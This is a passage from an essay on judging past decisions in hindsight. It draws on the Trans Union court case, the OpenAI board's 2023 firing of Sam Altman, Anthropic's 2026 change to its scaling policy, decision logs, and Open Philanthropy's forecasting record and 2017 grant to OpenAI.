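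Pritzker demanded an answer by the evening of Sunday 21 September, before the London stock exchange opened. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday at noon and didn't tell most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no documents in front of them, and they approved the sale after about two hours. He signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

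The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. The chief financial officer had told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. Nobody asked him why, asked to see his study, or asked whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours left. If the directors had questioned him, they would probably have heard that most senior managers thought the offer was too low. There was no emergency. Pritzker had set the deadline, and nobody asked him to extend it.

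The directors argued that later events had proved them right, since an investment bank had listed more than 150 possible buyers and nobody bought the company for more than $55 a share. The majority of the judges rejected this argument because they considered only the information reasonably available on 20 September. They also doubted that the search had been a fair test, since one serious suitor wouldn't bid unless Trans Union first cancelled its agreement with Pritzker. Outcome bias would have excused the directors' carelessness in this case, though it usually makes unlucky people look worse.

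The court dealt with compensation separately. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* explains that the directors were personally liable, but owed shareholders only the amount by which the company's value on 20 September 1980 exceeded $55 a share. If it had been worth $55 or less, they would have owed nothing, even though their process would have been just as bad.

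Justice McNeilly, one of the two dissenters, made the good point that a two-hour meeting doesn't show how much the directors already knew. The five directors who worked for Trans Union had a combined 116 years of service there, the outside directors had a combined 78 years' experience as chief executives, and the board had seen the results of an 18-month consultants' study just the month before. McNeilly thought such people could make an informed decision on the spot. The majority answered that the board had never considered selling the company and had no valuation of it, and that the directors' experience didn't supply one.

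The majority seems to have the better argument. But the trial judge had sided with the directors, so the six judges split three to three, even though they applied the same rule to facts that hardly anyone disputed. Reviewers of less formal organisations with worse records should expect to disagree at least as often.

A real emergency doesn't excuse a careless process. The Delaware Supreme Court compared Trans Union with Signal Companies, whose directors took a couple of hours to approve a $480 million sale of oil and gas interests in the early 1970s. Signal needed cash, and an energy crisis was changing the value of those assets. A judge temporarily blocked the sale anyway, partly because the board had no current appraisal. The judge ruled before the sale went through, so knowing how it turned out can't have affected the decision.

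### What a movement can borrow from the law

A reviewer of the AI safety movement can borrow the cut-off date and apply it to good news as well as bad. The burden of proof also seems worth borrowing, so that a critic who calls a decision rushed has to name something people could have found out in time. When somebody else sets the deadline, as Pritzker did, a reviewer should ask whether that person stood to gain from the hurry.

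Gross negligence is too low a bar, though. Delaware courts use it to decide whether directors should pay damages, and they want to leave managers free to take risks. A foundation choosing whom to fund next can reasonably ask for more, since the fact that no court would hold someone liable for the last $10 million is a weak reason to give them another $10 million.

The law also depends on things that most of the movement lacks. A board has known members and votes on a known date, but nobody in the AI safety movement ever voted to neglect public policy. Trans Union's directors were supposed to get a good price for shareholders, while people who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe have no such figure to compare their results with. Courts can make witnesses answer questions, which a critic on a forum can't do. OpenAI comes closest to being an exception, since its firing of Altman involved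 a board, a vote and, eventually, testimony under oath.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Hundreds of employees demanded his return, investors led by Microsoft backed them, and the board agreed on 21 November to rehire him. People still disagree about whether he deserved to lose his job, but a review of the process can look at how the directors prepared without settling that question.

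A committee of two directors from the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode (OpenAI, 2023). WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

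Those findings are compatible, because a decision can be both lawful and rushed. But they don't settle whether a board should dismiss its chief executive when it is allowed, but not required, to do so. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that the review found that the board should not have fired Altman, which goes further than WilmerHale's words. She was right that the summary never explained where the loss of trust came from.

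The directors who commissioned the review had an interest in a finding that supported Altman's return, and OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODAloop, 2024). But some conclusions favour the old board. Taylor told reporters the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, and WilmerHale judged that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons.

Much more evidence came out in 2025 and 2026, when several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost in May 2026. The jury wasn't deciding whether the board had handled the firing well, so its verdict isn't evidence for either side of that argument.

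The testimony suggests the directors took a long time to lose confidence in Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo. He told the court he had spent months gathering evidence, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial about accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony.

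One of the board's best-known complaints is especially easy to misjudge in hindsight. Toner testified that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly in November 2022 and few people foresaw the reaction, so the failure to tell the board sounds more outrageous now than it would have then. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with the board. An email from that week would show how strong the concern was before anyone knew how important the launch would be.

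### What the directors left unchecked

The directors had doubted Altman for a long time, but they did little to check the case against him. Sutskever said that most or perhaps all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The memo included her claim that Altman had misrepresented what a company lawyer thought about a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked the lawyer. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people, but he didn't know whether anyone had, and he hadn't thought of talking to the people named in the memo himself. By 2025 he had concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

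*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati made a similar claim under oath in 2026. She said that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board, and that she didn't believe him. Her testimony doesn't show that the directors had checked enough, because they didn't have it in 2023 and it comes from the same person who gave Sutskever the story. A short conversation with the lawyer would have given them a second source.

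Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). It isn't clear when she first told them she wanted him to stay. But if the main source of the evidence opposed the dismissal, the directors needed to know that before they voted, especially since they were about to make her interim chief executive.

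### Secrecy is not the same as haste

Toner has said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to fight them as soon as he suspected anything. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

They also had reason to think that their chance to act might not last. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She claims that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Whether or not that is true, Sutskever testified that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. The directors could have lost their four-to-two majority if one of them had left and an ally of Altman had taken the seat.

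Here the risk of losing the opportunity depended more on how many people knew about the plan than on how many days passed. Suppose each extra person the directors consulted had a 10% chance of leaking the plan. Consulting five people would carry a 41% risk of a leak, and consulting eleven would raise it to more than two-thirds. That is a fair argument for talking to three or four people instead of thirty, but it doesn't explain why the directors neglected work that required no extra people.

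Toner said the OpenAI board members who fired Altman had discussed dismissing him for more than a month. In that time, they and their lawyers could have written an explanation for the staff, decided what to tell Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, and agreed what to do if employees threatened to leave. WilmerHale found that the board had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders the weekend of the firing about a possible merger, which looks more improvised than planned.

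Planning for a revolt, like planning for the loss of FTX's money, required only seeing that it was possible, not predicting it. The directors already had the facts they needed to see this. Altman was the public face of the company, its largest investor had billions at stake, and many employees were waiting to sell shares whose value depended on the company staying intact.

Secrecy also lost most of its value once the directors had announced their decision, yet they gave employees almost no explanation for days, perhaps on legal advice. They could have suspended Altman on 17 November, told the staff why, hired investigators and heard his side before making a final decision. That would have kept the advantage of surprise and still allowed a proper inquiry. It might not have worked, since Altman could have organised against a suspension too. WilmerHale's published findings don't cover whether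 the directors considered this option.

Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance who testified for Musk, gave the directors some support. Musk's legal team asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He testified that a board cannot accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If those facts are right, they gave the board a strong reason to act, but not to act that Friday without having spoken to the lawyer.

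The directors had fairly good grounds to believe that they could lose their chance if word spread, so it was sensible to tell few people. But they should still have checked the memo's main claims with at least a couple of colleagues and planned for a revolt. On the available evidence, they had been moving toward the decision for a long time but rushed its execution. That would be just as true if the employees had accepted a new chief executive, although WilmerHale would probably not have been hired to investigate.

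### Did beliefs about AI cause the hurry?

Later evidence counts against the idea that the board acted so quickly because a breakthrough had convinced it that powerful AI was very close. In the week after the firing, Musk and other prominent people in technology publicly wondered what Sutskever had seen at OpenAI that scared him (Fortune, 2023). WilmerHale later found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Toner has also denied that a technical advance frightened the board. She and the new board disagree about a great deal, so their agreement on this point is more convincing.

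Sutskever said in his deposition that "the process was rushed", and that he thought this was because the board was inexperienced in board matters.

His testimony has weaknesses. He gave it almost two years after the firing, in answer to a question from OpenAI's lawyer, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had publicly regretted his part in the firing within three days, and he later testified that he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Someone in his position might remember the process as worse than it seemed at the time. Still, inexperience, unlike short timelines, would account for the board's lack of a prepared explanation or a plan for a revolt.

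Beliefs about AI may have made the decision seem more important without making it more urgent. Toner has said that two executives told the board in October 2023 that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks. A director who agreed would care strongly about who ran OpenAI, but could still have spent another two weeks making sure. To blame the hurry on a belief that advanced AI was close, a critic would need something like a message from that autumn in which a director gave that as a reason to vote quickly.

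## What records can settle and where they mislead

If a message turned up in which an OpenAI director argued for a quick vote because advanced AI was close, it would show what that director told a colleague in November 2023, but not whether the other three agreed or whether the vote was a mistake.

A record is more useful if someone wrote it before the result and had little to gain by slanting it. The table uses these two tests to roughly rank seven kinds of record by how well they show what decision-makers were thinking.

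| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages and minutes | What people told each other, who objected, how long they took | What they said by phone or kept to themselves |
| Court exhibits | The same, for the documents that lawyers chose to file | What the unfiled documents would add |
| Dated numerical forecasts | How likely someone thought a result was | Whether the choice was a good one |
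| Published rationales | Which reasons and options an organisation would defend in public | Which reason decided the matter, who objected |
| Later interviews and testimony | Events that nobody wrote down | How strongly the speaker held a view at the time |
| Dated outside criticism | That someone had thought of an objection | Whether it deserved to persuade anyone |
| Market prices | What people with money at stake expected | Why they expected it, or what the decision-makers believed |

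The order depends on the question. A reviewer asking whether outsiders could have foreseen a failure should start with the last two rows, because minutes show only what insiders thought.

### Emails, minutes and exhibits

People write private messages to get something from the reader. An email to a possible donor is partly a pitch, and a memo to a board may leave out whatever would delay the board's decision. Minutes, written up after the meeting and often with a lawyer's help, tend to record what the board decided and omit most of the doubts. An objection in the minutes is therefore good evidence that someone objected, but the absence of one is weak evidence that everybody agreed.

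Private records can still add information that no public document contains. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which he wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's public announcement that December described a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity without needing to make money, and it didn't mention Google. Someone who read only the announcement wouldn't have known that rivalry with a particular company was part of the thinking. The two documents are compatible because Altman could have wanted both things, but the email can't show which he wanted more.

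Documents filed in lawsuits are a skewed sample, because each side's lawyers choose the lines that hurt the other. During their dispute, Musk and OpenAI both published selections from the same correspondence. American courts also usually let people keep their lawyers' advice confidential. The directors who fired Altman had consulted lawyers beforehand, so some of the most careful thinking about the firing may be in documents that outsiders will never read. A reviewer who finds a damning sentence in an exhibit should look for the rest of the thread before relying on it.

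### One policy change and several reasons

Published rationales are easier to find, but organisations write them for particular readers. Anthropic published an unusually full one in 2026. The company had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for handling severe risks from its models, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

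Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

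Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explained the change differently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that he doesn't "think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem". He saw the change mainly as a way to fix flaws in the old policy. He thought that policy had put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that their models weren't dangerous, because the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop work with little benefit to the public.

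All of these reasons may be sincere. When a decision needs several people's approval, they may approve it for different reasons, but an outsider can't tell which reason persuaded the board. Karnofsky also admitted that the company was addressing many audiences, and that any wording would have left some of them with the wrong message. A published rationale is good evidence of what an organisation was prepared to defend, but much weaker evidence of why it made the decision.

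Published documents can settle narrower disputes. After the change, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky had written in his post that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in the policy that it might. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, helps here because it contained a clause saying that Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic published that clause more than a year before anyone used the argument behind it.

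That doesn't show the commenter misremembered. Employees may well have described the policy as firmer than its text, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression. A 2024 email in which an employee made the promise would settle the question. Recollections are weaker evidence because people's memories shift towards the outcome they now know. Their best use may be to help a reviewer work out which documents to look for. For example, Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, which anyone with access to the company's messages could check in an afternoon.

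Market prices have an advantage over these other records because traders who misstate their opinions lose money. But a price reflects only the outcome people are betting on. The odds on SB 1047 becoming law helped predict what the governor would do, and didn't show whether backing the bill was worth the effort. Someone with enough at stake can also prop up a price, as Alameda had good reason to do with FTX's token, and most of the movement's decisions never had a market.

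### Critics who spoke early

When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical essay about the change, looked for an earlier statement where he had done so. The commenter found him sceptical of Anthropic's research and public relations, but found nothing that called this policy empty.

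Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had loudly made predictions of that kind at a gathering in 2024, in front of thirty or more people. The first commenter answered that those thirty should certainly give him credit. But everyone else was relying on witnesses' memories of a two-year-old conversation, which typically differ slightly. Nobody outside the room knew exactly what he had predicted, how confident he was, or what else he had predicted that day.

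Both had a point. If three of the witnesses separately wrote down what they remembered, their accounts would be decent evidence of the gist, though not as good as a dated page, and dated pages did exist. The commenter pointed to a November 2025 post in which Mikhail Samin argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) complained that the policy no longer included the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised in 2023, and asked what a commitment meant if the company could walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, citing its defined process for amendments. The complaint concerned a different promise from the pledge to pause, so it is evidence of early doubt about Anthropic's commitments, but not a prediction of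 what the company did in February 2026.

Criticism like this and Hoffman's 2017 attack on the OpenAI grant prove that objections were available, but not that a sensible person who read them at the time would have changed course. That depends on what evidence the critic offered and whether there was a good reply. Almost any decision has some critic. If thirty people comment regularly on the movement's decisions, and each attacks one decision in ten, picked at random, the chance that a given decision has at least one early critic is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. There is better evidence that an objection was persuasive if a well-informed person with no stake in the matter changed their mind after reading it, or if a decision-maker had no answer to it.

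How often a critic has been wrong also matters, but people quickly forget mistaken warnings because few people repost a warning about a project that turned out fine. For example, two critics might assess the same forty decisions, ten of which fail.

| | Warnings | Warnings followed by failure | Failures with no warning | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic who attacks everything | 40 | 10 | 0 | 25% |
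| Critic who attacks eight decisions | 8 | 5 | 5 | 63% |

The first critic can truthfully claim to have predicted every failure, but only by warning about every decision. A quarter of all the decisions failed, so a warning from this critic should leave a reader's estimate of failure at 25%. The second critic missed half the failures, but a warning from her should raise that estimate to 63%.

To build a table like that for a real critic, a reviewer has to find the warnings about decisions that went well and decide what counts as failure before looking. Many warnings will be too vague to score as right or wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score long-range forecasts from past decades and found that people had often stated them too imprecisely to judge. The reason given in a warning should also match what went wrong. For example, someone who said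 that FTX would fail because regulators would ban crypto trading was wrong about the mechanism, even though FTX did fail.

In the same thread about Anthropic, one reader mocked the company for being surprised that its capability thresholds were ambiguous, implying that people had warned it all along. Another asked for evidence that anyone had predicted that Anthropic would become unable to rule out a dangerous capability long before it could show that a model had one. He knew of nobody who had, and one person replied, "It's something I thought in my head."

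### What 743 scored predictions show

Decision-makers can best avoid that sort of argument by writing down probabilities beforehand, as Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has done for years. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, studied the forecasts that its staff attach to grants. The internal write-up for a grant has an optional table where the investigator enters a probability, a prediction and a date, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by 1 January 2018. The same investigator usually marks the prediction true or false later.

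By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and the staff had marked 743 as true or false. They were fairly well calibrated. For example, things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of these, which is a small sample.

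A good forecaster needs more than calibration. Someone who says 50% for every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict a toss. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

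Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only a little better than that. Prieto notes that untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a big forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. The staff's weakness was in resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. They scored 0.037 for resolution, where 0.25 would be perfect. This may be because they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Since about half the predictions came true, the Brier score should be roughly 0.25 − 0.037 plus whatever they lost through poor calibration. That leaves only about 0.004 for poor calibration, so the staff judged their own uncertainty well.

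If an Open Philanthropy file gives a milestone a 60% chance and the grantee misses it, the organisation's forecasting record is a reason for a reviewer to take the 60% at face value rather than treat the miss as a sign of overconfidence. The reviewer should be warier of forecasts that success is nearly certain.

The study has limits, most of which Prieto lists himself. Investigators chose their own questions and scored their own predictions. Another 487 predictions were overdue and unscored, often because the grant might be renewed, and they may differ from the rest. Only 13% of all the predictions were about events four or more years away, so the record has little bearing on grants that take a decade to produce results. Some predictions were about the funder itself, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant, and a funder can make that prediction come true by setting its standards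 too low. Even a perfect score on milestones wouldn't show that the grants did any good, or what would have happened without them.

Forecasts by outsiders can also help show whether people had good reason to think time was short. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Dated forecasts like these show what informed people expected in a given year, so a reviewer needn't rely on how fast progress looks now.

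Open Philanthropy also made a practice of publishing changes of mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he had come to take risks from AI seriously and to think better of effective altruism. He had once assumed that experts must have good reasons for not worrying about AI, but later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He added that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. For anyone reviewing a decision made in 2017, the post is an excellent record of what he believed in autumn 2016, but it is less reliable about what he believed in 2007, which he was recalling from memory.

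### A decision log, field by field

A decision log is a dated entry, written when people make a decision, that a reviewer can later check against what happened. It needn't be longer than a page. The entry should start with who decided and what they chose, then give the deadline and who set it, because people will ask about that first if the decision was hurried. It should then list the rejected options, with the best case for each, and the reasons for the decision in order of importance. If the reasons aren't ranked, the organisation can later present whichever one held up best as the main reason.

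The writer should also record the strongest objection and who raised it, what the group didn't know, and what it would have taken to find out. Next come a few forecasts, each with a probability, a date and someone other than the writer to score it. The last fields are for the signs that would make the group reverse the decision and a date for reviewing it.

Anthropic's policy change is a good test case because nobody yet knows whether it will turn out well. The sample entry below draws on the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement, the policy text and Karnofsky's post. The forecast questions and review date are this report's suggestions, since the company published neither.

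| Field | Sample entry | What an outsider can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Date and people | 24 February 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approve the change unanimously | What advice the board got from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it has to consult |
| Decision | Stop promising to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Promise delay only in narrower cases, such as a clear lead over every competitor with a highly capable model | How the company would decide that its lead was clear |
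| Deadline | None from outside. Leaders see a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years | Whether product plans or politics affected the date |
| Rejected options | Wait until the last possible moment. Draft the new policy but hold it until the escape clause applies. Publish new risk reports and keep the pledge. Define the higher safeguards so that they are easy to meet | Whether anyone with a vote preferred one of these |
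| Reasons | Tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Government is unlikely to act soon. One company can't meet the hardest security requirements alone. The old rules distort risk assessment | The order of weight |
| Unknowns | Whether public goals will push staff as hard as the threat of a pause did | What the company did to find out |
| Strongest objection | Rivals will take it as permission to weaken their own promises | Who objected inside the company, and how strongly |
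| Forecasts | By 24 February 2027, will another leading developer publish comparable risk reports? Will Anthropic have weakened a safety goal because it couldn't meet it? | The probabilities staff would have given |
| Signs of failure | Perfunctory risk reports, abandoned goals, rivals citing the change when they drop safeguards | What would make the board restore the pledge |
| Review | 24 February 2027, by someone who didn't work on the policy | Whether the company has set its own date |

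The entry shows that a year passed between Karnofsky's first push and the new policy, and that he took private feedback on drafts and responded in writing to several alternatives. He still called the change urgent and wished it had come much faster. These facts don't settle whether Anthropic made the right choice. The forecasts row would help most, but it has the least public information.

Some gaps may never be filled. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax limits on military use of the company's models. If Karnofsky's dates are right, that dispute can't have started the change, but it could have affected the timing. Karnofsky also has a private document on when a unilateral pause would be a good idea, and its contents would fill much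 of the row on signs of failure.

This sample is weaker than a real log because it was written after some of the consequences. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That news belongs in a dated note under the entry, and the entry itself should stay as written. Defenders of the change will cite the pause as proof that Anthropic didn't need a pledge in order to pause, while critics will cite it as proof that Anthropic could have kept the pledge.

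Forecasts in a log should be worded to limit disagreement about how to score them. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or greatly slow its development on the basis of a policy like this. Anthropic later paused releases, which is different from pausing development, and the policy may not have been the reason. The company had already clarified in April, in its version history (Anthropic, 2026), that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Karnofsky's forecast probably holds as written, but two fair-minded people could score it differently.

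Anthropic keeps something like a public log of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method of getting past the company's own safeguards that works at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. The page gives a target date of 1 January 2027, the test for success, and the company's report that it finished in October. That is more than most organisations publish. But the page expresses the likelihood of success only as "moderate confidence", which could mean 50% or 80%, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

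### What logs cost and whether they help

Forecasting need not take busy people much time. Open Philanthropy's staff usually spent seconds or minutes on each forecast. A full entry takes longer, perhaps an hour, so it makes sense for large or irreversible decisions but not for every small grant. Prieto thought that improving the Brier score would take considerably more work per prediction, and wasn't sure it would be worth it.

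Legal exposure is a more serious worry. A foundation that writes "10% chance this speeds up dangerous research" may one day have that line shown to a jury, and Kamin and Rachlinski found that jurors who know about a disaster are much more likely to call a skipped precaution negligent. But Trans Union's directors lost partly because they had so little evidence that they had asked questions. A note that someone had asked why $55 a share was at the low end, and had got a sensible answer, would have helped them a great deal. An organisation that expects lawsuits should agree with its lawyers in advance on what to record, and then record it consistently, because a log kept only for the decisions that look good is worse than no log.

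People may also write defensively, making safe predictions and padding their lists of risks so that no result can embarrass them. Karnofsky's account of the old Anthropic policy suggests this is most likely when a finding could have serious consequences. Staff knew that one finding could halt the company, and he felt a pull towards not finding it, although he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. If people can lose a promotion over a bad forecast in a log, the log will soon contain only good forecasts. It is better to reward people for keeping complete entries and to have somebody else pick a few of the questions.

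The evidence that logs improve later judgement is thin. Logs clearly preserve what people believed, which memory doesn't. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect their students' errors only because they had the original answers on paper. There is some evidence that practice with scored forecasts makes people more accurate, and Open Philanthropy gave that as one reason for its forecasting system. But Prieto's study didn't compare investigators who made forecasts with those who didn't, so it can't show that forecasting led anyone to choose better grants.

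The evidence that records affect actual decisions is mostly testimony. Karnofsky helped write Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards, and found that putting everything in one place exposed the weakest points. Afterwards, when colleagues proposed loosening a safeguard, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He is describing his own work, so his account should be discounted somewhat. But the effect he describes doesn't depend on good forecasts, because people seem to choose more carefully when they expect to explain themselves in writing.

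## A worked review of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy chose to explain its grant to OpenAI in writing, largely because the grant was large and unusually structured. The page that Open Philanthropy (2017) published that March is the best public record of the decision, since its writers couldn't have known about ChatGPT, OpenAI's for-profit company or the firing of Sam Altman. The person who investigated the grant reviewed the page but didn't write it. Because the page was public and OpenAI staff reviewed it before publication, Open Philanthropy was unlikely to include any doubts it had about OpenAI's leaders.

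### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend however it liked. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to push for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

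Open Philanthropy thought that a few organisations outside universities and government would probably be essential to reducing risks from AI. These organisations employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art and were openly trying to build transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, with a start-up called Vicarious as a possible third. It expected that working closely with one of them would encourage safety research inside that organisation and make it more respectable elsewhere. The case for the grant therefore depended on the partnership, although Open Philanthropy also expected that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own.

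Open Philanthropy explained the grant's size partly by its beliefs about timing. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important and to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred being close to OpenAI, where it could respond to events, to backing a single line of research. It did not assign a probability to any of these judgments.

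Open Philanthropy did say it would later check whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions or Open Philanthropy's views, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the main risks. It planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant.

The page ends with a disclosure of personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits. Open Philanthropy didn't disclose how many other advisers it had or whether these two stayed out of the discussion.

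The advisers were probably right on that question. Even a hostile critic, Ben Hoffman, wrote that people widely saw OpenAI as a close competitor to DeepMind. The ties are more troubling when it comes to whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted. Open Philanthropy called them "highly value-aligned with us" and cited no outside opinion. Friends and relatives may know someone's character better than a stranger, but they are also the least likely to report something bad about it.

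### What critics wrote in April 2017

Hoffman published a broader attack, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, about two weeks before his post on the price of the board seat. He argued that if OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, a second strong laboratory would put pressure on DeepMind to skip safety work, and publishing the results would help less careful groups catch up. He thought it more likely that the research wasn't leading there, in which case OpenAI would draw money, talent and Karnofsky's attention away from groups like MIRI that worked on the long-run problem.

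In the second post, Hoffman observed that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI eventually expected to have. He reasoned that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's visible support. He worried that a year later, people deciding where to give would take the grant as an endorsement.

| Objection in April 2017 | What happened later | Did it anticipate events? |
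|---|---|---|
| People will take the grant as an endorsement | Critics and defenders of the grant both came to think that it encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI | Largely, though nobody has measured the effect |
| OpenAI will cause a race with DeepMind | Competition intensified, especially after ChatGPT, and drew in many more companies | Partly |
| Published research will help careless rivals | OpenAI stopped publishing many details of its leading models | Mostly not |
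| OpenAI's research probably isn't relevant to superintelligence | OpenAI's models became some of the most capable in the world | No, on the evidence so far |

Readers gave Hoffman some good answers at the time. One pointed out that Google Brain, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook's AI laboratory had been doing advanced research before OpenAI existed, so calling it a two-way race made little sense. Another thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, particularly in Asia. A third said that OpenAI had already given up on openness, despite its name.

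Neither of Hoffman's posts predicted the events that critics now cite most often: OpenAI setting up a for-profit company, Open Philanthropy losing its place on the board, and directors accusing the chief executive of misleading them. In much of his first post, he objected to OpenAI's existence. Because OpenAI had already been running for more than a year, that objection counts against the grant only to the extent that the grant made OpenAI richer or more respected.

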